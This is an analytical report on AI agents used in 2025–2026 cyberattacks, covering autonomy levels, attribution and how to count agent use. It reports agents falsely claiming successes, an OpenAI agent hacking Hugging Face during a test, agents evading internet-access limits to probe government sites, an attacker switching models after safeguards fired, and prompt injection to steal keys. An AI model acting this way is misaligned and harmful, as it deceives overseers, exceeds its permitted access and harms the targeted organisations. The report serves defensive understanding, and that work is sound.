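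In August, Gambit reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI programming tool, to break into seven organisations. In Gambit's September case, where it noticed Cairn, the attackers got into 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 card records, according to Claims Journal. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes an October attack on OpenCode, an AI programming service. OpenCode's founder said that an autonomous model had been attacking its systems continuously for 48 hours. The attacker got into the accounts of 1.4 percent of users and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700.

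### A lone activist

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) known as GTG-50029 used Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had gained internal access to at least 14.

The activist stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data and student applications, some from minors. Agents also copied about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including users' political opinions. The campaign ran for a month on stolen AI keys.

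The activist's use of the data may be worse than the theft. With Claude's help, the activist built a search engine that combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from other leaks, including national health identifiers, and put it on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. A past party donor could now appear in a search next to details from an unrelated health leak. Stolen databases are often large and badly organised, and making them searchable by strangers used to take a good deal of programming.

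The activist used agents to do reconnaissance, review code and check findings from different AI models. The activist also used Claude to help exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. The exploit worked against at least four victims.

### The cases side by side

Anthropic reported all the GTG cases in the table. The information on the credential theft comes from SiliconANGLE's account of Google's September report, and the information on the website campaign comes from Fagerland and Claims Journal. Where the table gives no narrower date, the activity took place sometime in the period Anthropic's report covers.

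| Case | Dates | Targets | Reported results | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state espionage | December 2025 to August 2026 | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations; drone technology; identity records from a North African authority | Phishing, work inside networks under direction, sorting stolen data |
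| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, state link unproven | December 2025 to August 2026 | About 50 organisations in several countries | Data from an education company and a government agency; access to a retailer | Reconnaissance, search for new flaws, collection of public material |
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | December 2025 to August 2026 | Companies in many sectors, especially software providers | No total; one breach exposed thousands of customer organisations | Exploring victims' systems and copying data |
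| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminals | December 2025 to August 2026 | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | One AI vendor and at least one earlier victim; no access to the unreleased model | Reconnaissance and attacks on many targets in parallel |
| GTG-50029, French-speaking hacktivist | Spring 2026 | 42 organisations linked to European politics | Internal access to at least 14 | Reconnaissance, code review, copying records |
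| Credential theft, suspected criminal | Second quarter of 2026 | Third parties, attacked from one victim's cloud systems | Thousands of credentials in under six hours | Scanning, collecting credentials, fixing technical problems |
| Website campaign, Chinese-speaking operation | From 25 September 2026 | More than 1,200 websites in four countries | More than 100 companies breached; extent of data theft unknown | Finding flaws and breaking in |

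These numbers don't give comparable success rates. The activist got into at least a third of 42 targets, while the website campaign succeeded against about 8 percent of 1,200. The activist chose organisations for political reasons and persisted with them, and Anthropic counted only access to their internal systems as success. The website campaign took its targets from a largely automated feed, and at least one of its successes was an isolated support site. Some of the 1,200 attempts may also have been unfinished when Reuters counted them.

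Despite a low success rate, the website operation had more than 100 victims in a little over three weeks because its agents could work on many sites at once.

### How Google's assessment changed

Google can observe how threat actors use its model, Gemini, and its Mandiant division investigates break-ins for clients. Its reports of February, May and September 2026 therefore give a useful second view of the same months.

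On 12 February, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that it hadn't yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operations achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It had noticed growing interest in agents and found one tool that was advertised as able to create and run them, but it had no evidence of such abilities in real attacks. In most of its examples, a model advised a human. The Chinese group APT31, for example, had Gemini analyse flaws and plan tests against particular American targets while the group tried out an agentic hacking tool.

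Google reported this three months after Anthropic published its account of GTG-1002. Google was describing what it had seen itself, and GTG-1002 used a competitor's model. The two companies also applied different tests. GTG-1002 relied on known techniques, so a reader could believe Anthropic's whole account and still agree that it contained no breakthrough. The account is harder to reconcile with Google's statement that it had seen no agentic abilities in the wild, unless Google meant only the kind of tool sold in criminal markets.

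By 11 May, when Google described a move towards industrial-scale use, it had more concrete examples. It had found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop, the first such case it had identified. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication on a widely used administration tool, but attackers still needed a valid password. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google alerted the software's maker, which may have prevented this. Google inferred AI use from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an apparently made-up severity score.

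Google also described a suspected Chinese-linked actor who used agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent cybersecurity platform in East Asia. The agents kept a record of the systems they found, switched between tools according to the results, and checked possible flaws. Google said the agents needed little human oversight, but it didn't report that they had broken into either target. Google's phrase "industrial-scale" covered generative models in general, so it doesn't mean that most threat actors were running agents. Google said that attackers, like other users, most often used these models for research and troubleshooting.

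The September report included the six-hour credential theft, but Google said it had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. The two statements are consistent if a full pipeline must include the initial break-in. An espionage group with suspected links to China had been trying to build a system with Gemini that would handle the early stages of an intrusion by itself. The group was still working on it when Google disabled its accounts and other assets.

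John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told The Hacker News that it was now safe to assume every threat actor used AI in some way and had benefited. This is an assumption about AI in general, not a count of groups using agents. He was most worried about speed, and expected criminals to prefer attacks that finish before defenders can respond. The six-hour theft is a good example, but it was only one case.

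Google's assessment kept changing. On 30 October it published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to dealing with "machine-speed intrusions" by threat actors who use agentic frameworks, and in November it reported, for the first time, an attack with no human involved at any stage. Part of the change since February may be due to investigators learning what to look for, but models had also improved. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that autonomous attacks were becoming more common mainly because the tools had become much better at programming and at using other software over the past year.

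### Familiar weaknesses, less labour

The attackers in Anthropic's cases used stolen credentials, phishing, exposed services and unpatched devices, all of which would be familiar to most defenders. Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique.

Some of the flaws they used were new. The activist exploited an undocumented one in WordPress, and GTG-10007 found others in security products. Finding and exploiting a flaw is an old technique even when the flaw is new, but that may not reassure the program's owner, who has no update to install if its maker doesn't know about the flaw. GTG-50020 comes closest to using a new technique. It took keys from an AI vendor by planting instructions for an automated system to follow, which works only if the victim uses AI. Researchers had warned about this for years, but until recently few organisations had systems that could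 be attacked this way.

The website campaign, which isn't in Anthropic's report, fits the same description. Claims Journal describes one large company whose main web application had no way in for the agents. The agents searched public records for related systems, found a control panel, noticed a subtle weakness in it and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost three decades, was impressed. A good human tester might have taken the same route, but would have had to spend those hours on a single company.

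The cases differ from older ones most in how much human labour they required. One activist ran a campaign against 42 organisations and also built a search engine. The operator of the website campaign wrote a few lines of instructions and had agents attack more than 1,200 sites. Anthropic says campaigns like those of GTG-50029, GTG-50014 and GTG-20006 would previously have needed teams. It has no control group to prove this, but the claim is easy to believe for the activist, because one person could hardly have done so much by hand in a month.

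Anthropic argues that intent, rather than sophistication, is now the main thing that separates state groups from criminals. Its own cases only partly support this. Small actors matched the Russian spies in how many organisations they could attack and how much data they could handle. But neither the criminals nor the activist did anything quite like GTG-20006's hotel operation, which combined guest records with data from people's devices to follow up on particular officials and drone makers. That took patience and a clear idea of whom to look for, and a human still chose the targets.

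With cheaper labour, Anthropic also expects attackers to go after victims who would previously have brought in too little to justify the effort. A small online shop with an old flaw in its website may have escaped for years because no skilled intruder would spend a day on it, but an attacker can much more easily spare 23 hours of an agent's time.

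## How much of an operation runs without a human?

A threat actor can leave one task entirely to agents and approve every step of another. GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group, chose each target by hand, but its scheduled jobs renewed stolen logins and copied files out of victims' cloud storage without human involvement, so a single autonomy rating would not accurately describe the whole group.

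### From conversation to scheduled jobs

Anthropic's September 2026 report arranges its cases by how autonomously Claude worked. At the low end, people used Claude as an engineering assistant for malware, phishing kits and surveillance tools. Further up, Claude ran commands on victims' networks, collected passwords and copied data while a human made each targeting decision, as GTG-20006's operators did. At the high end, teams of agents explored, broke into and stole from several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal human input. The company puts the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the criminals who attacked AI companies and the lone activist in this group. It also describes two kinds of work that ran without a human: GTG-20006's scheduled jobs, and the thirteen agents that GTG-10007, the group with students in Hunan, used to collect public documents.

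The fully unattended jobs were also the least demanding. Downloading public documents requires no break-in, and an ordinary script can renew a login before it expires. These tasks are easy to leave unattended because little can go wrong and a failure would be a minor setback. The affiliates' agents had some human input, but they had to find their way around cloud systems that neither they nor their operators had seen before, which is much harder to do unsupervised. The number of human interventions is therefore a poor measure of autonomy unless we also know roughly how often the agents faced something unexpected.

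GTG-50020, the group that attacked AI companies, used two arrangements at the same time. In one, the operator kept a file for each target setting out what the agents should work on. The agents explored and attacked in parallel, and their findings went into a running report only after passing a second test for working access. In the other, agents attacked live websites without supervision. Anthropic doesn't compare how often each arrangement gained access, which would show what the human contributed.

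GTG-10007's search for new flaws and its reconnaissance continued while its student operators were away, with lead agents splitting the work among many others. The operators mostly built and adjusted the system, read what it produced, and stepped in when there was an intrusion to pursue. They seem to have saved their limited attention for victims they had already broken into. Even during those intrusions, according to Anthropic, Claude listed the machines on the victim's network, collected passwords and moved from one machine to the next.

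### What people kept for themselves

Anthropic attaches two caveats to its range. The first is that humans still make the decisions that matter most to them. They are heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the agents' work.

This is plausible because an agent lacks information about what a spy service wants to learn this month or which buyer a criminal trusts. But the three kinds of decision can take very different amounts of human effort. For GTG-20006, choosing targets meant picking particular officials and companies, while the operator of the campaign against more than 1,200 websites picked a kind of victim and let a largely automated feed supply the names. GTG-1002's operators spent only a few minutes reviewing and approving work that had taken hours. And criminals had already handed over part of the money-making by August 2025, when one had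 Claude read victims' financial records to work out how much to demand.

The other caveat is that a more autonomous operation isn't necessarily more harmful. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but the severity of a break-in depends on many other things. Several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic reported came from operations in which a human directed every step, though the company doesn't name them. Its claim is still plausible, because a person who knows what to look for can do more damage with access to one ministry's email than unattended agents do on a website that holds only product-support pages.

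Autonomy can increase total harm without making any single intrusion worse, since a hundred small thefts may add up to more than one large one. Describing autonomy and harm as separate is therefore accurate for a single victim but less accurate for all victims combined.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign that it called autonomous. A Chinese-speaking attacker used an agent, running on a DeepSeek model, that looked for targets and their flaws, found attack tools and started attacks without human intervention. The confirmed impact, however, came from flaws that the attacker exploited by hand.

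### Three attackers' servers compared

In October 2026, TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security division, published a more direct comparison of levels in *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX"). After a run of data leaks from web systems at Japanese organisations, TrendAI researchers examined three servers that attackers had left exposed, containing their tools, target lists, results, logs and command histories. ARTEX is an agent-based hacking tool that other attackers had used against Japan and South Korea.

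The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a server running a platform that divided the work among 44 agents. The platform covered reconnaissance, breaking in, keeping access, copying data out and writing reports, and it could produce fake login pages in Japanese. In a short period in October, it targeted at least 19 identifiable organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. It had a report on each organisation, all in the same format with an index of evidence. The researchers took this consistency as a sign that the platform had run a structured process, because an operator's own notes would have been less regular.

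TrendAI says the 19 organisations "were subjected to validation activity". Validating a flaw means checking that it is real and usable, which can stop well short of theft, so 19 is the number of targets, not victims. The number of agents shows only how finely the platform divided the work, since one agent could do the same jobs in sequence.

A human led the operation on another server and used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. In one intrusion, the attacker broke into a server for maps and geographic data that still had its default password, and took land-ownership and commercial records, Windows passwords and email. The campaign lasted 24 days in August and September. One aim seems to have been to break into other people's AI services and run models on them cheaply.

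On the remaining server, AI had only helped to write the operator's tools and scripts. The operator was experienced and had settled habits for automating work and keeping evidence. Between January and October, the operator ran an estimated six or more campaigns against the devices that connect company networks to the internet, mostly using published flaws and passwords left in configuration files. The target lists included organisations in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia.

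The clearest case of theft in this comparison comes from the human-led operation, and the operator who used AI least had been active the longest. This fits Anthropic's second caveat but supports it only weakly, because the 44-agent platform had been active only briefly when the researchers found it, and three exposed servers are too few to compare results by level. TrendAI also doesn't know which models the attackers used, so differences between models could explain some of what it saw. It found no sign that the three operations shared an operator.

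In the comparison, attackers used all three ways of working against Japanese organisations in the same few months, so they evidently don't all move from one level to the next at the same time. An experienced operator with reliable scripts may see little reason to hand the work to agents, while someone with less skill gains much more from a ready-made platform.

### What ran unattended in Google's case

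On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Its main case was a system on an exposed server that turned security updates into attacks.

When a software maker fixes a flaw, it publishes new code, and anyone can compare that with the old code to see what changed. The system did this continuously for popular web applications. It used several language models to work out which flaw a change had fixed, wrote an exploit for it and then ran the exploit automatically (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The victims would be organisations that hadn't installed the update yet. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that an update is public from the moment of release but protects only those who have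 installed it (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026).

Writing an exploit for a patched flaw suits automation because the update narrows the search to a few changed lines and the system can test each exploit by running it. An agent has less of both advantages when it looks for an unknown flaw in a large program. According to Riley, Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on flaws that already have a fix than to hunt for zero-days.

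The server also held data taken from victims, apparently French websites in media, entertainment and education. It contained scripts for exploring a victim's systems, guessing passwords and installing backdoors, and one for deleting rival attackers' backdoors.

Google's attribution rests on thin evidence, and Google named neither a group nor a state. Otto reports that the evidence is a set of Russian comments in the system's code, including an instruction to enter access keys in a configuration file rather than in a chat. The comments are evidence that somebody who wrote or set up the system used Russian, but the author and the user may be different people, and comments are easy to copy or fake. The instruction about access keys also sounds like something a coding assistant would write to the person it was helping, in which case it shows only which language that person was using.

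Much less is public about the results. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and that some AI-generated exploits failed. Stolen data on the server shows that someone got into victims' systems, but the data could have come through the automated route, the password-guessing scripts or an operator working by hand. It is also unclear who ran the scripts for exploring a system after the break-in. If a human did, the unattended part of the operation ended with the break-in.

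Google described the case more narrowly than some of the coverage did. Otto wrote that Google believed AI had run the whole attack, with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion. In the sentence he quotes from the report, Google claimed only that threat actors had, for the first time, completely automated finding and exploiting flaws. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that it was the first example Google had identified of a threat actor using language models to find a flaw, write the exploit and use it to gain access. Both statements cover only the steps up to gaining access. GTG-1002's operators and most of the threat actors Anthropic described stayed involved in the later stages: spreading through a network, choosing what to steal and making money from it.

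Most of the other activity in Google's report was less automated. One threat actor used Cairn, the program behind the campaign against 1,200 websites, in an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Another ran a customised platform between late August and early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for flaws. Riley says such frameworks automated individual steps of live intrusions. Google also highlighted a campaign against PaperCut, a maker of print-management software, in which attackers are believed to have used language models to build their exploits and compile lists of targets. That campaign hit hundreds of organisations, far more victims than are on record for the French websites, although the claim about autonomy is weaker.

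### Which attack was first?

Three of the best-known claims to a "first" in this field are about different things. The table compares them with the website campaign, which neither Reuters nor Fagerland called a first.

| Case | What was new, according to its reporter | What ran without a human approving each step | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | First reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI | Most hands-on work at most stages | Chose targets; approved attacks, use of sensitive credentials and thefts |
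| Criminals' zero-day, reported May 2026 | First zero-day exploit that Google believes a threat actor developed with AI | The claim doesn't concern autonomy | Planned to use the exploit against many victims |
| Website campaign, from September 2026 | No claim to be first | Search for a way in, and the break-in, over about 23 hours | Wrote brief instructions; could add hints |
| Patch-based attacks, reported November 2026 | First automation of finding a flaw, writing an exploit and gaining access that Google had identified | Everything from a published update to an attempted break-in | Set up the system; role after a break-in unclear |

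The three claims can all be true because they use different criteria. Anthropic's "first" is based on how many stages of an intrusion the agents carried out and linked together, even though humans approved the important steps. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the May case as the first of its kind that Google had identified. That claim is based on who wrote the exploit, and a human could have directed everything else. The November claim is based on the absence of a human, but over a shorter stretch of the intrusion than GTG-1002's agents covered.

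Google's November claim to have seen a "first" can be challenged with two other cases. By August, Anthropic had stopped GTG-50020's unsupervised agents, which looked for flaws on live websites and exploited them. From late September, the website campaign's agents found their own way into companies. Neither group of agents worked from software updates, and it isn't clear how often either wrote a new exploit rather than reusing an old one, so Google's more exact description may still fit only the case it reported. But Google means only that this was the first such case it had seen, and nobody has published the date when the patch-based system first broke into anything.

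Google may also have applied a looser test in November than in September. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported that, as of September, Google hadn't yet seen an end-to-end attack. If an end-to-end attack includes stealing data, the November case hasn't clearly met that standard, because the public claim covers only how the attacker got in. TrendAI (2026) reported in July that an agent had run reconnaissance and spread through a target's network on its own. Together, the two cases would make up a nearly complete intrusion, but they were separate operations.

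An incident in the summer of 2026 complicates all these claims. Otto mentions that an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face during a test, with no threat actor behind it. The incident, which came before Google's report, is evidence that AI can carry out an attack that no human directs, but not evidence of what criminals and spies are doing.

### The British forecast

In May 2025 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, which is now less than four weeks away. It judged that skilled people would still have to be involved, but expected skilled attackers to keep experimenting with automating parts of an attack, including finding and exploiting flaws.

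The part about experiments has clearly come true. Whether the main judgement has held depends on the word "advanced". Without that word, Google's case would nearly refute the forecast, and would fully refute it if the automation continued past the break-in. The case is much weaker evidence against the forecast as worded, because the system attacked websites through flaws that already had a fix. John Hultquist of Google said in a statement quoted by Matthews that attackers mostly weren't using groundbreaking methods and were still targeting known, unpatched flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. TrendAI's researchers said much the same of the attacks on Japan, which they compared to "looking for unlocked doors" (quoted in The Hacker News).

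The record on "advanced" operations depends on what "advanced" means. If it means exploiting flaws that nobody else knows, GTG-10007's agents found some by themselves, but Anthropic reports no successful break-in with them. If it means a long operation against a well-defended target, the nearest cases are GTG-1002 and GTG-20006, and humans made important decisions in both. Costello told Information Age that well-resourced states still had an edge in sophisticated, long-running, targeted operations. According to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026), Ken Sajo, an analyst in the investigation, thought such attacks were at an early stage and expected more sophisticated ones.

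The forecast has held for threat actors on the public record. Some of their attacks have been almost fully automated and others have been advanced, but no published case is clearly both. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closest to a counterexample, because a technology company is a harder target than an unpatched website. But that break-in was an accident during a test, and the forecast was about the threat from people who attack computer systems.

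The forecast deserves only modest credit for this. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35 percent, so the forecast still allowed a substantial chance of such an attack. The public record is also least complete for the kind of attack it describes. The cases in Japan, the French websites and the Cairn panels came to light because somebody left a server open. A group capable of an advanced attack is less likely to make that mistake, so if one took place in 2026, its victims may not know yet.

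## How common is agent use, and who is in a position to know?

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of intrusions that involve AI agents. Calculating one would require a representative sample of intrusions and a dependable way to tell whether an agent carried out any step of each. AI developers, investigators, people who find attackers' servers and people who run decoys each hold part of that information. They have published many counts, some very large, but these are counts of other things, such as banned accounts or login attempts.

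teiss' *When AI Becomes the Attacker* judged that it would be inaccurate to say AI drives most attacks. That is probably right, because intruders managed well with stolen passwords and simple scripts before agents existed, and those methods still work. But it leaves open whether the share is nearer 1 percent or 30.

### What AI developers see

Apart from the operator, the developer of a hosted model has the best view of an agent at work. It can read the operator's instructions, the model's replies and the agent's requests to use tools, so it rarely has to guess whether a model was involved. It sees much less of the victim, so it may be unable to check an agent's report that it has copied a database. GTG-1002's agents sometimes reported successes that never happened.

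A developer also cannot see what attackers do with other companies' models. Open-weight models are a larger gap, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's supervision. If attackers switch to such models after a developer bans them, that developer counts fewer abusers while the number of attacks stays the same.

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 accounts is the most detailed count made from a developer's position. Anthropic banned these accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study includes only banned accounts for which investigators had enough detail to match the activity to known attack techniques, and it doesn't give the total number banned for such activity.

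Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3 percent) had used Claude to develop malware. The sample excludes attackers who use no AI or only other models, so this figure is not the share of all attackers who write malware with AI. It may not even hold for all the hackers Anthropic banned, because someone who spends weeks building malware probably leaves more detail to analyse than someone who asks two questions.

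The study doesn't give a rate of agent use either. About 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, but a person can use it just to write a program, then run the program by hand. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, had used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. Some of those users may have asked for advice and typed the commands themselves.

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as a shift towards more dangerous use, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The score measures how worrying the misuse is. They explain that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and they designed it so that an account could score highly with no known victim. The rise is therefore stronger evidence about what Anthropic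 was finding than about harm.

Guru and colleagues also write that the number of threat actors using AI is growing. It probably is, but percentages within a selected sample can't show that. Changes in the type of activity are more useful. In the second half of the year, they recorded 8.9 percent more searching for user accounts on victims' systems and 12 percent less development of malware and other resources. Someone who lists the accounts on a victim's system has usually already got in, so these changes fit a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out. But the changes are modest, and they come from the same selected sample.

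The number of accounts can differ from the number of attackers, because one person can open dozens of accounts and a thief can use somebody else's, as GTG-50020 and the French-speaking hacktivist did with stolen keys. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack agent that takes over other people's access to models. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) connects the market that resells discounted access to American models with stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. A developer that bans a reseller's account may have stopped one criminal, or it may have cut off fifty customers, most of whom only wanted a lower price.

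### What investigators have to infer

Incident responders, the specialists a victim calls in after a break-in, can often establish what an intruder reached and took, but the agent's conversation stays on the attacker's side. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth* that Unit 42 could name the DeepSeek model in the campaign it investigated because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Without such exposure, an investigator has only the commands, files and network traffic.

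Investigators often look for evidence of AI use in the style of the code, as Google did with the zero-day exploit it reported in May. Textbook-style comments are a reasonable sign that a model wrote some of the code, because models tend to explain each step and criminals have little reason to do so.

Such comments are only weak evidence that an agent was involved. A person may have asked a chatbot for the code, pasted it into a file and carried out the intrusion by hand. They may also have copied it from a legitimate programmer who used an AI assistant, which becomes more likely as models write more software. The absence of such comments doesn't rule out an agent either, because anyone can delete them from AI-written code. In the sample that Guru and colleagues studied, about ten accounts used Claude to develop malware for every one that used it to move through a network, so an investigator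 who took AI-written malware as proof of an agent would often be wrong.

An agent's behaviour is more promising evidence. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that require visitors to provide something revealing before they get what they want. One service requires a written record of a change before it releases some passwords. Models differ in how they word and organise such a record. In laboratory tests with 15 candidate models, this approach identified the correct model about 90 percent of the time. A separate method identified the correct harness out of four in 92 percent of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

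That result is impressive, but counting agents requires telling them apart from people and scripts, which is a different problem from choosing between 15 known models. The method also depends on services built to elicit writing samples, so a company that finds an intruder on its ordinary mail server can't apply it afterward.

Investigators also can't rely on how visitors identify themselves. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ordinary bots posed as AI agents in 414,210 visits to one online marketplace, where they were testing stolen passwords. It also describes a real agent that posed as a desktop browser. A count based on these labels would have included the bots' visits and missed the agent.

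Even when an attacker is correctly identified as an AI agent, a criminal may not have sent it. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 30,000 scans, potentially by agents, in the records of a public web security service. The agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access, and on three occasions they tried to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The paper links at least some of this activity to agents that earlier investigations had attributed to OpenAI. An Australian official who correctly recognised an AI agent's attack in those logs would have been wrong to conclude that a spy or a criminal had sent it.

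Victims could help by publishing what their investigators find, but few do. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs is an exception. According to *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, the ministry confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026 that compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. Tenable lists this as one of seven related incidents. Such a list is good evidence that these attacks happen, but calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable attacks without agents.

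### Counting attackers' own servers

Servers that attackers leave open, like the Cairn panels, show both sides of the work, but only for careless operators. The largest recent counts of this kind are for ARTEX, a tool used in attacks in Japan and South Korea. Its developer intended it for authorised testing.

In November 2026, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reported 2,557 systems that were hosting the tool or had hosted it, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet. Only ten systems, or 0.4 percent of the total, exposed their full databases, according to Gibson's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Nearly everything Check Point learned about how people used ARTEX came from these ten, which belonged to the people who had configured the tool worst.

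In those ten databases, operators typically set a goal and then did little more than check progress. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the agents exchanged or produced 400,791 messages while pursuing 292 objectives, without further instructions from the operator. DeepSeek's Flash models appeared most often, and American models appeared on three of the ten systems, but ten systems are too few to estimate which models criminals prefer. One operator switched to Chinese models after Anthropic's Opus 5.5 triggered safeguards, which shows how a developer can lose sight of an attacker who is still working.

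The 400,791 messages also measure activity, but they are a poor measure of damage, since the campaign earned its operator nothing. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the 292 objectives as 292 targets. An attacker can set several objectives for one target, so the number of organisations involved may have been much smaller.

Other counts of ARTEX from about the same time are quite different. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported more than 1,400 exposed copies, at least a tenth of them running alongside other malicious tools. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gave 8,427, a figure researchers drew from internet scans. Much of the difference is because the larger figure includes every control panel seen between 1 June and 24 November, although the median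 panel stayed reachable for only eight days. About 4,200 were online in the final week.

None of these figures is a count of threat actors. The figure of 8,427 panels is a count of internet addresses, so a panel that moved to another server is counted twice. The Hacker News notes that many of the panels belong to researchers and authorised testers. One operation can also run several panels, as the campaign against 1,200 websites did with Cairn. Scans also undercount, because they miss every panel behind a firewall, where a careful criminal would keep one.

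The trend is more informative than the total. Fewer than ten new panels appeared each week in August, but 900 to 1,300 appeared each week after the developer withdrew the code on 8 October. Double counting can't explain growth that large. Some of the growth must be curiosity, because the withdrawal and the attacks brought the tool a lot of publicity, but ARTEX clearly became much easier to find and more popular in two months.

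At least one suspected state group apparently failed to secure its panel, although Fagerland expected state groups to do so. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that Vapor Panda, a group it links to China, had used ARTEX to target more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike said it had recovered the agents' transcripts from a control server that was intermittently exposed. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings. If CrowdStrike is right, exposed servers can reveal some state activity, but only where the operators were careless.

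### What decoys count

A honeypot is a decoy system built to attract attacks. It records whoever attacks it, so it doesn't depend on attackers' mistakes. However, it counts only attempts. Breaking into a honeypot harms nobody, and a high count doesn't mean that the same attackers could break into a real company.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes a decoy designed to tell agents from scripts. It contained hidden instructions addressed to language models, a technique called prompt injection. An ordinary script can't interpret these instructions. A person can follow them but takes longer to reply than a model does, so the decoy also timed the replies. In about three months, it recorded eight potential agents in more than eight million hacking attempts.

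*Hunting for AI Hackers*, an account of the same project, put the proportion at "well below 2.5%" of attacks and placed agent use in the earliest stages of technology adoption. That was a fair description at the time but is now mostly of historical interest. Even then, one in a million wasn't the share of attackers who used agents, because a simple script that tries thousands of passwords adds thousands to the total, while an agent that looks around once adds very little.

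The test also became less reliable as models improved. It can only catch agents that follow the hidden instructions, and Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. Agents may also recognise the decoy. In one experiment the researchers cite, a hacking agent correctly identified 97 percent of the honeypots when given hints about what to look for, and 19 percent without them. A low count from an old trap could therefore mean that few agents came, or that more capable ones recognised the trap and left.

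Another problem is that a trap that needs a conversation may get few chances to work. *Ghost Without Shell* (Valeros, Sladić and Garcia, 2026) describes eleven decoys that accepted logins through SSH, a standard way of controlling a remote computer. In more than 99 percent of sessions, the visitor never opened an interactive shell in which to type commands and read the output. A conversational trap would have had fewer than 1,400 of the 177,622 sessions to work with. Some of the rest may still have come from agents, because an agent can send single commands too.

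In December, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published a count of attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems, recorded by its worldwide network of decoys. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports that these attempts rose steeply. Ordinary scripts can carry out such attacks on AI, and the count doesn't show how many involved an agent.

AWS did describe one agent in detail. It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes and tried five ways of moving test data, changing method whenever one failed, according to *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* ("AWS decoy test: AI agent races through 94 intrusion commands in under 13 minutes") (林, 2026). This is much better evidence of an agent than the millions of attempts, but it comes from a single visit.

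| Source | What the decoys counted | Total | What the total contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworr | Attempts over about three months | 8,130,731 | 8 potential agents |
| Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, an undated dashboard for the same project | Interactions | 16,629,593 | 14 potential and 3 confirmed agents |
| Valeros and colleagues | Logged-in sessions over 15 days | 177,622 | 99.23 percent non-interactive |
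| AWS, as reported by Sugue | Attempts to exploit AI systems in one quarter | About 6.2 million | Roughly nine times the total from early 2026 |
| Lenhard | Requests to 14 fake AI servers over four weeks | 426,832 | About three quarters only checked what the server offered |

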